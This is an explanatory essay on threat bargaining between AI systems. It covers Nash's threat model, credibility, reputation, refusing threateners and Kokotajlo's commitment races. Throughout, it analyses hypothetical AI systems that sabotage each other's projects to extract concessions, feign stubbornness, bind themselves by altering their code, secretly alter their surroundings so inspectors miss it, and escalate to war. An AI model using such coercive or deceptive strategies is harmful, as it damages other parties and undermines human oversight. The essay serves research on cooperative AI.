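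Measured from the threat fallback, the product of gains is largest at (2.5, 4.75), on the line between (4, 4) and (2, 5). The parties can reach this point by playing the (2, 5) outcome with probability three quarters and the (4, 4) outcome with probability one quarter. Treutlein reports the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these are the gains over the threat fallback, not the payoffs. Treutlein also lists the columns as the first player's actions, but the threat is an equilibrium only if the column player gets the second payoff, as it does here.

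A gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if no one could make binding commitments. Such commitments make a good deal possible, but they also make B's threat possible, and the harm to A is greater than the benefit.

The lack of side payments partly protects A, because between (4, 4) and (2, 5), B gains only half a unit for each unit A gives up. If the same payoffs were in a common currency and A could pay B, S would be 8, v would be −5, and the division would be (1.5, 6.5).

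### Nash's conditions on the parties' options

Nash also derived this solution from a list of conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. He kept versions of his 1950 conditions and added two about what each party can do if the talks fail. The set of possible deals stays the same throughout.

- Losing options never makes a party better off.
- There is some way to limit each party to a single option without making A better off, and likewise for B.

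The second condition amounts to assuming that each party has a best threat. Together with the earlier conditions, these two determine the result. Let V be A's payoff in the equilibrium of the threat game, and suppose A loses every option except its best threat. By the first condition, this can't make A better off. By the second, B can also be limited to one option without making A better off. Each party now has only one possible action if bargaining fails, so the fallback is fixed and the 1950 rule applies. That rule gives A at least V, because A's best threat secures V against anything B might do. A must therefore have been getting at least V before these restrictions. The same holds for B, and since the two equilibrium payoffs lie on the frontier, neither party can get more.

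Nash's conclusion depends mainly on the first condition, as the sabotage example shows. Suppose only A can sabotage, and for some technical reason A can do nothing else if the talks fail. The fallback is then (5, −3) through no choice of A's, and the 1950 rule gives A 9. Now suppose A regains the ability to build on its own. By the first condition, losing that option couldn't have made A better off, so getting it back can't make A worse off, and A must still get at least 9. Anyone who thinks A should get only 6 has to accept that A loses 3 units by gaining a harmless option. A critic can accept this on the grounds that the new option makes the sabotage a choice, and therefore a threat, but must then reject Nash's condition.

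Schelling's examples are compatible with the condition. His negotiators gain by giving up the option to back down, but they do this because they have no other way to commit. In Nash's model any party can bind itself to any one of its options, so it never needs to give up the others. Where nobody can make commitments, extra options can hurt, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. They defend the condition from the standpoint of an arbiter, who should at least not punish parties for revealing what they can do.

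### The CoCo value

Adam and Ehud Kalai arrived at the formula with side payments by another route. They split any two-party game into a cooperative part, in which both parties get the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each gets half the difference. For payoffs x and y, this is

(x, y) = ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2) + ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2).

In the cooperative part the parties want the same thing, so they take the best outcome. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, which they settle at its minmax value. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the sum of the two. In the sabotage example, the cooperative part gives each system 5 and the competitive part transfers 1 from B to A, so the result is again (6, 4).

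The CoCo value is also the only rule that meets five conditions set out in Kalai and Kalai's 2011 article:

- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- A party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell gets the larger share.
- Adding a constant to one party's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
- A new option that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- A new option never lowers the share of the party that gains it.

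None of these conditions mentions threats or a disagreement point, but the rule they single out rewards threats in full.

The Kalais also found that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all coincide with theirs when side payments are possible. This agreement is weaker support for their solution than it seems, because with side payments the usual bargaining rules all divide the gain over a given fallback equally, so their results can hardly differ once they start from the same threats. The Kalais' conditions are better evidence because they don't assume that the parties threaten each other.

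In Fearon's account of war, private information is one of the main reasons deals fail, and the 2010 draft extends the CoCo value to some cases of private information. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport and the beach. The first earns 20 cents per hot dog and knows whether the day will be sunny, while the second earns $2 and doesn't know. On their own, they would expect $10.30 and $88 a day. If they shared the forecast and sold in different places, they could expect $182 in total, of which the CoCo value gives the first seller $55 and the second $127. The first seller's best threat is to stay at the airport every day and compete with the second there. On a sunny day, this would cost the first seller $23 and the second $80.

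The sellers never carry out these threats. They only calculate what the competitive part would be worth, and one pays the other accordingly. This works only if they can check each other's abilities or earnings. If A's strength is a hidden flaw in B's defences, A can't let B check it without losing that advantage.

Finding v is easy when the options fit in a table, but Kalai and Kalai note that the minmax value is of little use in games too large to solve, such as chess. A real contest between two AI systems would probably have far more possible moves than chess, so even two honest systems that agreed to use Nash's formula might calculate different values for v.

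### Threats among more than two parties

Harsanyi extended Nash's solution to any number of parties. For each possible group, he considered the zero-sum game between the group and everyone else, in which each side acts as one party and tries to maximise its total payoff minus the other side's. The value of that game is the group's threat power. In Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, a party's share is the average threat power of the groups it belongs to, calculated separately for each group size and then averaged across the sizes.

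A threat that would be useless against one victim can be profitable when the harm is spread over several. Suppose a joint project would give each member of a group 1 unit, and A alone can wreck it, leaving everyone with 0. With two members, wrecking the project would hurt both equally, so A gains nothing from the threat and each gets 1. With three members, A's threat power is 0 alone, 1 with either partner and 3 with both. A receives the average of these, 4/3, which leaves 5/6 for each of the others. As the group grows, A's share approaches a quarter of the project's total output.

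The 2017 working paper applies this to officials who must approve a project. A single official's power to refuse is worth 25 per cent of a large project's output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth 8.5 per cent. A penalty for refusing without good reason lowers these values. If a single official's penalty is a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a penalty of half the lost output would reduce it from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

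### What the parties must be able to commit to

Nash's model assumes that the parties can bind themselves to their threats. In a passage that van Damme quotes, Nash wrote that the threatener must "be compelled to carry out his threat", because doing so is generally not something it would "want to do, just of itself". Van Damme describes the model as relying on an umpire who enforces both contracts and commitments. Two AI systems would need a substitute for the umpire, such as code that each can inspect and neither can change. Otherwise B could reasonably doubt that A would carry out sabotage that also harms A.

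The outcome doesn't depend on who commits first. A's best threat secures A at least (S + v)/2 whatever B threatens, so A loses nothing by announcing it before B does. But B must be able to commit before the bargaining starts. If only A can commit, the result is the (9, 1) division.

The parties also commit only to what they will do if bargaining fails, not to what they will demand. If A could bind itself to reject anything below 9, B would do better by accepting 1 than by facing sabotage, even if B had a threat of its own. If both could bind themselves this way, they might lock in incompatible demands, like the two AIs that each insisted on 60 per cent. Nash's model rules out such commitments by having both parties make their demands simultaneously at the end.

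Abreu and Pearce show that a reputation for stubbornness can partly replace the umpire. In their model, two impatient parties act in every round while they bargain, as two countries might set their own pollution policies before signing a treaty. At any time they can sign an enforceable contract covering the rest of the game. There is a small chance that either party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, and a rational party can pretend to be one. They prove that as this chance goes to zero, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of Nash's threat model. A party can secure nearly its Nash share by demanding that share, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its Nash threat while it waits. The proof assumes that a stubborn type might follow this plan.

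Their reasoning shows why harming the other side helps in the sabotage example. Suppose A demands 6 of the 10 units, B demands 5, and both sabotage while they wait, getting −2 and −4 per round. B could have 4 by accepting A's offer, so it loses 8 per round by waiting. A could have 5, so it loses 7. Each would get 1 more if the other gave in than if it gave in itself. To make B willing to wait, A must therefore be somewhat more likely to give in at any moment than B is. So if neither gives in, B becomes convinced that A is stubborn sooner than A becomes convinced that B is. In equilibrium both must become certain at the same moment, so B has to give in at the very start with some probability, which is close to 1 if stubborn types are rare.

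Nash's division can therefore emerge even if no umpire enforces the threats, but the parties still need someone to enforce the contract. Otherwise, a party that gives in can't be sure what it will receive later, and a wide range of divisions becomes possible again, even with stubborn types.

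## The view that only a fallback a party would really carry out counts

In Nash's model, A gets 9 of the 10 units in the sabotage example if A alone can commit to sabotage. Suppose instead that A can't commit. It threatens to sabotage B's project unless B pays, B refuses, and the talks end. A now gets 6 by building and 5 by sabotaging. Sabotage can no longer make B pay, so A will build. B can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to pay.

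The credibility objection to Nash's model holds that a threat should affect the division only if the threatener would really carry it out. Treutlein points out that Nash's threats require an ability to commit that people often lack.

The objection does not apply to a threat if A has bound itself to carry out the sabotage, or if sabotage is in fact A's best move.

### How a party can bind itself to a threat

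Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that a threatener still has an incentive to bind itself, because a threat that succeeds costs nothing. The more certain the punishment, the less likely it is that anyone will have to inflict it. Besides handing the decision to someone else, Schelling describes several ways to become bound:

- A party can stake its reputation, so that backing down now would weaken it in later negotiations with the same opponent or with others.

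- It can sign a contract with a third party that makes backing down expensive.
- It can leave the other side the last chance to prevent the harm, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop.

A contract with a third party is a weak commitment because the other side can bargain with the third party for a release. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and promises a third party $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. An AI system that deposited a penalty with a third party would have the same problem. If it built a successor with fixed instructions instead, B would look for whoever could still change those instructions.

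The target can also bind itself, but it must do so before the threatener commits. Schelling mentions police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and can't be erased. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to a threat, so the driver has no reason to make one. Being hard to reach helps too, since a kidnapper who can't contact the family can't collect a ransom. Once A is bound and B knows it, the credibility objection no longer gives B a reason to refuse. Any reason to refuse even then would have to come from a policy B adopted in advance.

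### An equilibrium as the fallback

If neither party can bind itself, the natural disagreement point is the equilibrium fallback, in which each does what is best for itself, given what the other does. In the sabotage example, this gives (6, 4) with no payment, whether neither, one, or both systems can sabotage. Under Nash's model, by contrast, the division depended on who could make the threat.

Diffractor recommends a fallback of this kind in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, partly because Nash's rule gives every party a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others. Suppose A acquires a way to hurt B that costs A nothing and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under Nash's rule, A can now demand $500 for not using it. With an equilibrium fallback, A earns nothing by threatening harm that would cost A even slightly more than it brings in.

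The result changes if A benefits from harming B. Suppose that when B builds, A gets 6.1 by sabotaging instead of 5, perhaps because sabotage frees some capacity that A can use. A's best move after a failure is now to sabotage, and B's best response is still to build. The equilibrium fallback becomes (6.1, −3) and the division (9.55, 0.45), so a small change in A's payoff leaves B with almost nothing. If both systems could commit to threats, Nash's model would still give (6, 4), because B could answer A's threat with its own. The equilibrium fallback rules out B's threat, since B would still hurt itself by sabotaging A. It therefore protects a party from an opponent that would harm it out of spite, but can leave that party worse off than Nash's model would if the opponent profits from the harm.

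A might also change its goals so that it enjoyed harming B. A commenter on Diffractor's post argues that equilibrium fallbacks give agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that they want to take the harsh action. In the example, enjoyment worth just over 1 unit would be enough. The commenter doesn't consider this a very strong argument, because the scheme gives agents no reason to report their preferences honestly anyway.

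### Which equilibrium?

The sabotage example has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. One is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With illustrative payoffs, it looks like this:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| **A goes straight** | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. So (7, 2) and (2, 7) are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability two thirds and gets about 4.7 on average.

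Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties coordinate through a shared random signal. A device privately tells each driver whether to swerve or go straight, and neither can gain by disobeying, given what it has been told. Suppose the device picks "both swerve" half the time and each of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves a quarter of the time. A driver told to swerve knows the other will swerve with probability two-thirds. It expects about 4.7 whether it obeys or not, so it has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so it would do worse by swerving too. Each driver gets 5.25 on average, and they never crash.

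Diffractor's main reason for the change is that agents that can coordinate on a deal can plausibly coordinate on a fallback too. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than ordinary ones, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. The change makes no difference in the sabotage example, because neither system would choose sabotage whatever signal it received.

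Diffractor acknowledges two gaps in the proposal. The first is that there are usually many correlated equilibria and no obvious way to choose a fair one. In Chicken with side payments, the parties have 12 units to divide. A gets 8.5 of them if the fallback is (7, 2) but only 3.5 if it is (2, 7), and other fallbacks give every share in between. A and B would therefore have to bargain over the fallback before bargaining over the deal. A commenter suggests repeating this process in the hope that the disagreement shrinks each time, but concedes that it might never end.

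The other gap concerns bargains among more than two parties. The usual way to divide a surplus among many parties depends on what each group could earn by itself. But what A and B could earn together depends on what C and D would do. C and D might cooperate, act separately or fight each other, and each assumption leads to a different division. Harsanyi, in extending Nash's model, avoids the question by assuming that everyone outside a group unites against it. Diffractor presents equilibrium fallbacks as a promising approach to an open problem.

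### Whether an extra option can hurt

One condition behind the CoCo value is that gaining an option never lowers a party's share. Diffractor thinks this is the condition to give up, and uses Chicken to show why. Suppose A's car has no steering wheel. A can only go straight, so a sensible B will swerve. With side payments, the fallback of (7, 2) gives A 8.5 units. If A gains a steering wheel, B can reasonably expect A to swerve sometimes. With a fallback that treats the two drivers alike, A's share drops to 6.

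Diffractor attributes the problem to the assumption that a party can't get less once its other options are restored. Diffractor would make concessions to an opponent locked into a harmful action by pure accident, but sees no reason to concede as much to one that could act differently.

Chicken doesn't refute the condition within Nash's own model, where B can respond to A's lack of a steering wheel by committing to go straight too. The fallback is then a crash, with payoffs (0, 0), and the division is (6, 6) whether or not A can steer. Gaining the wheel hurts A only if B would swerve when the talks failed. The example therefore assumes that B's threat to crash isn't credible, which a defender of Nash's model would deny.

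A commenter on the post challenges the credibility objection more directly. The objection is about what A would choose once the talks have failed, but an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when breaking it would now get a better result. Such an agent can choose the policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down, and the commenter argues that it should, because that policy gets it the best result. It can do this with its steering wheel still in place, because going straight was always one of its options.

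If A is such an agent and its policy is to sabotage whenever B refuses, then A really would carry out the sabotage if bargaining failed. The threat therefore passes the credibility test, even though sabotage hurts A. But the policy is good for A only if B gives in. Against an opponent that never gives in, A gets 5 instead of 6.

### How repeated contact can make threats credible

The credibility objection looks strongest when A and B meet only once. If they keep interacting while they negotiate, a party may have a reason to carry out a costly threat even without a binding commitment.

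Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, studied two parties that take turns proposing how to divide a steady stream of income. If one rejects an offer, both choose actions that determine their payoffs for that round before the next proposal. An accepted offer binds them forever. Busch and Wen require each party's plan to be the best one for it at every point, including points the parties never expect to reach. This rules out any threat that a party would not want to carry out.

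Playing an equilibrium after every rejection always passes this test. In the sabotage example, if A and B always build while they disagree, they agree on (6, 4). Other fallbacks usually pass too. In one of Busch and Wen's examples, the parties bargain over how to divide 1 unit per round and play a prisoner's dilemma until they agree. Mutual cooperation gives each party 0.4, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, it gets 0.6 and the other gets −0.2.

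The second party can do better than an even split here. After it rejects an offer, it defects while the first party cooperates. The first party accepts this loss of 0.2 because the second party's next offer will make up for it. The second party makes that offer because otherwise they would return to an even split. After compensating the first party, the second party gains 0.4 from each round in which it rejects an offer, so it can hold out for about 0.7 of the income. The first party can do the same in another equilibrium. If both are very patient, any split between 0.3 and 0.7 is possible.

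This depends on the payoffs during the talks. In the second example, a lone defector gets 0.9 and its victim gets −1.1, so compensating the victim would now take more than defecting brings in. The only equilibrium is then immediate agreement on a nearly even split.

In the sabotage example, Busch and Wen's formulas allow A's share to be anything from 3 to 9.5, a wider range than Nash's model gave under any assumption about who could sabotage. At the low end, B sabotages whenever A rejects an offer, and both build whenever B rejects one. B loses 2 units in a round when it sabotages, but if it didn't sabotage, the parties would switch to the (6, 4) deal. B expects about 7 from continuing, so it prefers to accept that loss. In effect, the parties bargain from a fallback of (0, 4), even though no single pair of actions gives those payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman's objection to the guaranteed fallback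 doesn't apply here, because parties that meet repeatedly can act differently depending on who last refused an offer.

Some of these equilibria also include long delays, even though both parties are rational and fully informed. Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* also allows wasteful play while the parties disagree, and has them split the surplus from returning to the best available plan. So a fallback can be credible and still be very bad for both sides. Credibility rules out some threats, but when the parties interact repeatedly, it doesn't single out (6, 4) or any other division.

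### How a reputation for stubbornness supports Nash's division

Abreu and Pearce add rare stubborn types, which remove most of this uncertainty by leading rational parties back to Nash's division. The threat of sabotage is also credible in their model. If A is rational, it keeps sabotaging while it waits, because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn. Under their assumptions about the stubborn types, revealing this amounts to accepting the other side's offer. Sabotage is therefore A's best move during the talks, even though it hurts A in every round.

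Take the earlier case in which both systems sabotage while they wait, A demands 6 of the 10 units and B demands 5. A rational party gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. Let r be the interest rate, which measures how much the parties lose by getting their payoffs later. A's rate of giving in must be

r × (what B loses per round by waiting) ÷ (what B gains if A gives in).

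B loses 8 units per round and would gain 1, so A's rate is 8r. A loses 7, so B's rate is 7r. Because of this difference, B must sometimes give in at the start, with a probability given by Abreu and Pearce's formula. The table assumes that A and B are equally likely to be stubborn.

| Chance that each party is stubborn | Chance that B gives in at once | Rational A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 5.44 |
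| 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 5.68 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 5.90 |

B's average payoff is 4 in every row. A gets close to its Nash share of 6 only if stubborn types are extremely rare. If 1 in 100 are stubborn, more than half of negotiations begin with mutual sabotage. With an interest rate of 5 per cent per round, the sabotage can last almost 12 rounds before a rational party is certain to have given in. If both parties are stubborn, it never ends. So the parties may do each other a lot of damage even where Nash's division is a good guide to their average payoffs.

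Asking for more doesn't help B. If it demands 7 instead of 5, it has more to gain from A's surrender, but A has less to lose by waiting. The rates become 8r/3 for A and 5r/3 for B, which increases A's relative advantage. With a 1 in 100 chance of stubbornness, B now gives in at once 82 per cent of the time, and its average payoff is still 4.

Abreu and Pearce also allow stubborn types whose demands change over time or respond to what the other side does. A party still gains almost nothing by imitating these instead of the simple type that always demands its Nash share and carries out its Nash threat. This result doesn't require the parties to be especially patient.

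Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, return to Nash's two-stage game and develop his suggestion for choosing among its equilibria. They then apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats "much less problematic" than in Nash's original setting. They also extend the analysis to games in which the situation changes over time, as it would if one AI system were growing faster than the other.

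### Whether these conditions would hold between AI systems

Reputation can make a threat credible only if the parties meet repeatedly and the harm comes in stages. If A can only threaten to destroy all of B's stored work at once, carrying out the threat leaves nothing to bargain over in the next round, so A would again have no reason to do it. A could make the threat more credible by erasing the work a little at a time.

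For A to gain by posing as stubborn, B must also be unable to leave. In *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides on reputation in bargaining, Pei (2023) describes a result by Compte and Jehiel for parties with an outside option. Suppose A poses as a stubborn type that demands 9 units, but B can move its project out of A's reach and still get 2. B would rather leave than accept 1, so it never gives in, and A gains nothing from the pose. The result requires the outside option to be better than giving in but worse than the ordinary bargain. It also assumes only one stubborn type on each side, and Pei leaves open what happens with many.

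Abreu and Pearce's argument requires each side to see the other's actions, but sabotage of computer systems may be hard to trace. If B can't tell whether A caused a failure, A can't build a reputation by causing it. The argument also requires stubborn types to announce their plans at the start. Pei calls this assumption very important, because Wolitzky showed in 2011 that without it, a wide range of divisions becomes possible again.

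But if B could read A's code well enough to tell whether A was really stubborn, A could no longer pretend to be. It would have to become stubborn by binding itself, as Nash's model assumes. Reputation therefore matters most between systems that can observe each other's behaviour but not the reasons for it.

Leskelä suggests in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early advanced systems could be as hard for one another to read as human brains are for people, if developers build them much as they build current models. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because being trusted would let them make better deals. Even then, another system inspecting them might miss changes they had secretly made to their surroundings beforehand. If Leskelä is right, threats between AI systems might depend on reputation at first and on verified commitments later.

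The parties also need binding contracts, which Busch and Wen take for granted, as do Abreu and Pearce. Leskelä considers whether AI systems could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to check one another's commitments, but doubts that this would always be worthwhile. The systems might instead rely on chains of trust, in which A and C deal through B because both trust it. These are proposals, but some automated agents already use cryptographic commitments with real money at stake. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues cite studies in which such devices coordinate algorithmic agents facing adversarial opponents. They also warn that existing mechanisms can have privacy and integrity problems, and that users or mediators may manipulate them. A contract to transfer digital money is also easier to automate than one that stops one party from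 sabotaging another's project.

Abreu and Pearce's result suggests that a system for enforcing such contracts couldn't discourage threats just by enforcing only agreements that both sides had signed, because a reputation for stubbornness can have the same effect as an enforced threat. The enforcer would also have to penalize harm done during the talks. In the sabotage example, A loses at most 2 units from sabotage and B loses at least 6, and A's position relative to B improves by up to 6. A fine of more than 6 units for each round of sabotage, paid to neither party, would remove A's advantage from making the threat.

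## The view that rational agents should refuse to pay threateners

Once A has bound itself to sabotage unless B pays, B does better by paying, since it ends up with 1 unit if it pays and −3 if it refuses. But A would have had no reason to bind itself if it had known that B would never pay. The case for refusing is therefore that a party known never to pay ends up with 4 units here, while a party known to pay ends up with 1.

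The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this idea in 1984, imagining people who can't hide their dispositions from one another. Someone who always carried out threats could enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's answer was to become a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats even at great personal cost. Anyone who understood this would have nothing to gain by threatening them.

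### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Under causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice, an agent compares what each option would bring about given its current situation. If threatened, B would compare 1 from paying with −3 from refusing, and pay. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned of the threat. Functional decision theory often gives the same advice, because an agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in others' predictions of it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critical review, reports that the theory advises a blackmail victim to refuse to pay and let the secret come out.

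B doesn't need either theory to refuse. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent following causal decision theory can also commit in advance to a policy it expects to benefit from, as Schelling's police officers did with their numbered tickets. The theories differ only if B did not commit in advance. An updateless B then refuses anyway, because it would have wanted to make that commitment.

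Parfit doubted that this makes refusing rational once someone has made a threat. In his example, one of two people on an island has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave wins freedom by becoming a threat-ignorer. Then the bomb's owner forgets about the change and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to give up the coconut.

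A defender of updateless reasoning would reply that if B would give in whenever refusing looked hopeless, A could predict this and make the threat. But the islander died because the threatener made a mistake, and the value of always refusing depends on how common such mistakes are. Suppose some of the systems B might meet have committed to sabotage whatever B's policy is, while the rest check B's policy and threaten only if B would pay. If B always pays, it gets 1 from each system. If it never pays, it gets 4 from each system that checks and −3 from each of the others. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than 3 in 7 systems, about 43 per cent, have committed regardless of B's policy.

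B would do better still if it could pay only the systems that would have committed to their threats whether or not they expected B to pay. But then every threatener would want to look like one of them. If B pays fixed programs because refusing can't change what they do, A can send a fixed program with no authority to negotiate. Defenders of refusal answer that B should consider who sent the program and why, which helps only if B can find out.

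### Conceding just rarely enough

Never paying can lead to large losses when it fails to deter a threat. A softer policy, usually credited to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to accept unfair demands sometimes, but just rarely enough that the proposer does no better than by asking for a fair share. In one of Yudkowsky's works of fiction, children learn the policy by dividing 12 sweets. One child proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The fair split is 6 each. If the proposer asks for 7, the other child accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the proposer gets slightly less than 6 on average. If the proposer asks for 8, the probability drops to slightly below 6/8. The children don't regard a refusal as a punishment, since the unfair proposal may have been an honest mistake.

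The same calculation works for threats. Let F be what the threatener would get from the fair deal, C what it gets if the target concedes, and R what it gets if the target refuses. The threat doesn't pay if the target concedes with a probability below

(F − R)/(C − R).

In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. They can do better by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, a fair deal that gives each an average of 2. If driver A instead commits to going straight, driver B can swerve with a probability of up to 102/105, or about 97 per cent, without giving A more than the fair deal would. At 97 per cent, A averages 1.85 and B averages about −4, compared with the −100 B would get by never swerving.

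In the sabotage example, the policy lets B concede much less often. If the result without threats counts as fair, the fair deal gives A 6. If A demands 9, it gets 9 when B concedes and 5 when B refuses, so B can concede at most (6 − 5)/(9 − 5), or 25 per cent of the time. If A makes the threat anyway, B gets 1 a quarter of the time and −3 the rest, an average of −2.

The two cases differ because a crash would be a disaster for A, while carrying out the sabotage leaves it only 1 unit worse off than the fair deal. A 3 per cent risk of a crash is enough to deter A, but a loss of 1 unit has to be three times as likely as a gain of 3 to deter it. The table keeps A's demand at 9 and changes only what A gets if B refuses.

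| A's payoff if B refuses | Cost to A, compared with the fair deal | Most often B can concede | B's average if A threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 36 | 92% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | −2 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 3% | −2.9 |
| 6 | 0 | Never | −3 |

The less A would lose by carrying out a threat, the more often B must refuse it, and B must always refuse a threat that A would lose nothing by carrying out. So the softer policy helps B most against threats that would also ruin A, and it is almost the same as never paying when A can damage B with little loss to itself. If A gets more than 6 from sabotage, as in the earlier case where it got 6.1, refusing can't deter it. A is then giving a warning, and B has to treat the sabotage as part of the real fallback.

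A threatener also loses nothing by bluffing. Suppose A demands 9, but will drop the threat and accept the fair deal, worth 6 to A, if B refuses. If B concedes a quarter of the time, A averages 6.75, so it does better by bluffing. B can safely concede only to a demand that A won't follow with a better offer. But if B refuses to reopen talks after any unfair demand, it also loses deals with parties that come back because they have learned something new.

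B also has to know A's payoffs. If B can't tell whether A would get 5 or 5.9 from sabotage, it can safely concede only 3 per cent of the time, and if it knows nothing about A's payoffs, it should never concede. A threatener therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out its threat would hurt it. This is a new version of the private information problem in Fearon's account of war.

### What each side regards as fair

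The softer policy judges demands against a fair deal, and the parties may not agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal. When they meet years later, this difference leads to all-out war.

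The gap between the two standards can be tiny. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, where A's payoff grows with the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives A 47.60 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 47.62. If A insists on the second figure and B never accepts more than the first, they fight over about 0.02 units. Under the softer policy, B would accept A's demand about 99.8 per cent of the time.

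But small disagreements do little damage only if refusal would leave the demanding party much worse off. Suppose that A in the sabotage example sincerely thinks it should get 6.5, the division based on what each party can guarantee itself, and will sabotage if it gets less. B, who thinks 6 is fair, can accept only two thirds of the time. A would therefore sabotage a third of the time over a disagreement of half a unit, and B would average 1.3 instead of the 3.5 it would get by always accepting.

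An older proposal by Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni discusses, avoids random refusal. Each party offers a series of fallback deals, each worse for itself than the last and also slightly worse for the other side. If the fair deal gives both 100, the next might give the offering party 98 and the other 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. The two series should meet short of conflict, and neither party gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that a party may not want to take part. If one party, A, is confident that the other, B, would back down from a fight, A may worry that a procedure for avoiding the worst outcomes would make B bolder. B could promise not to ask for more just because A had joined, but B would have to prove what it would have done if A had not.

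The policy also doesn't clearly separate threats from hard bargaining. In the Kalais' example, one party can spend 1 dollar to earn the other 101, and Nash's formula gives each a net gain of 50. If the second party thinks a fair net gain for the helper is 10, it can agree to a demand for 50 only a fifth of the time. The helper then usually doesn't help and both get nothing, although few people would call that carrying out a threat. The policy's formula uses only payoffs, so it doesn't need a definition of threats, but the old dispute about the baseline becomes a dispute about what F should be.

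Refusing every threat would also stop some useful threats from working. Suppose people promised to cut the power of whichever system attacked first. If doing so would leave them worse off, their promise would be a threat, and a system that ignored all threats would ignore it. Defenders of refusal can say that a rational agent should respect penalties it would have agreed to in advance, but this again requires the parties to agree on which penalties are fair.

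### Commitment races

Refusing works best if A learns B's policy before committing. In the next table, the policies are the choices in a game, and A's payoffs are listed first.

| | B pays if threatened | B never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A never threatens** | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| **A threatens regardless** | (9, 1) | (5, −3) |

A does best by not threatening if B never pays, and B does best by paying if A threatens regardless. Both (6, 4) and (9, 1) are therefore equilibria, and each party wants to fix its policy before the other does. This is again a game of Chicken, played here with policies. B's policy of never paying even fits the definition of a threat, because it commits B to an action that would lower both parties' payoffs by 4 units each unless A gives up its demand.

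Kokotajlo calls this contest a commitment race. It arises among agents he calls consequentialists, which look only at the expected results of their actions and not at how the situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. The first agent to commit can largely control what the others do.

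A party commits "first", whatever the order in time, if it commits before learning what the other has committed to and the other learns of this before making its own choice. Working out what an opponent will probably do can count as learning it. This gives a party a reason to commit before it has thought very much, which can lead it to commit badly. Both parties may also commit without knowing what the other has done, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

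Kokotajlo argues that even a capable system might make such a foolish commitment, because the race pushes systems to commit early in their development, when they may know less than people do now. He isn't reassured that brutal threats are rare among people, because AI systems might bind themselves just by altering their code, prove more easily that they had done so, and have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he doesn't claim that such commitments are the most likely outcome.

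Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and he thinks $5 is fair, he gives them the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. Committing earlier doesn't help them, because his response is the same whenever they commit. Kokotajlo agreed that such an agent is not a consequentialist in his sense, but he wasn't confident that people would build AI systems that reason this way. He thought developers who asked experts for a theory of rationality would probably get causal decision theory or Nash equilibrium. A system might also pick up such reasoning early in training and be caught in a race before it learned to reason better.

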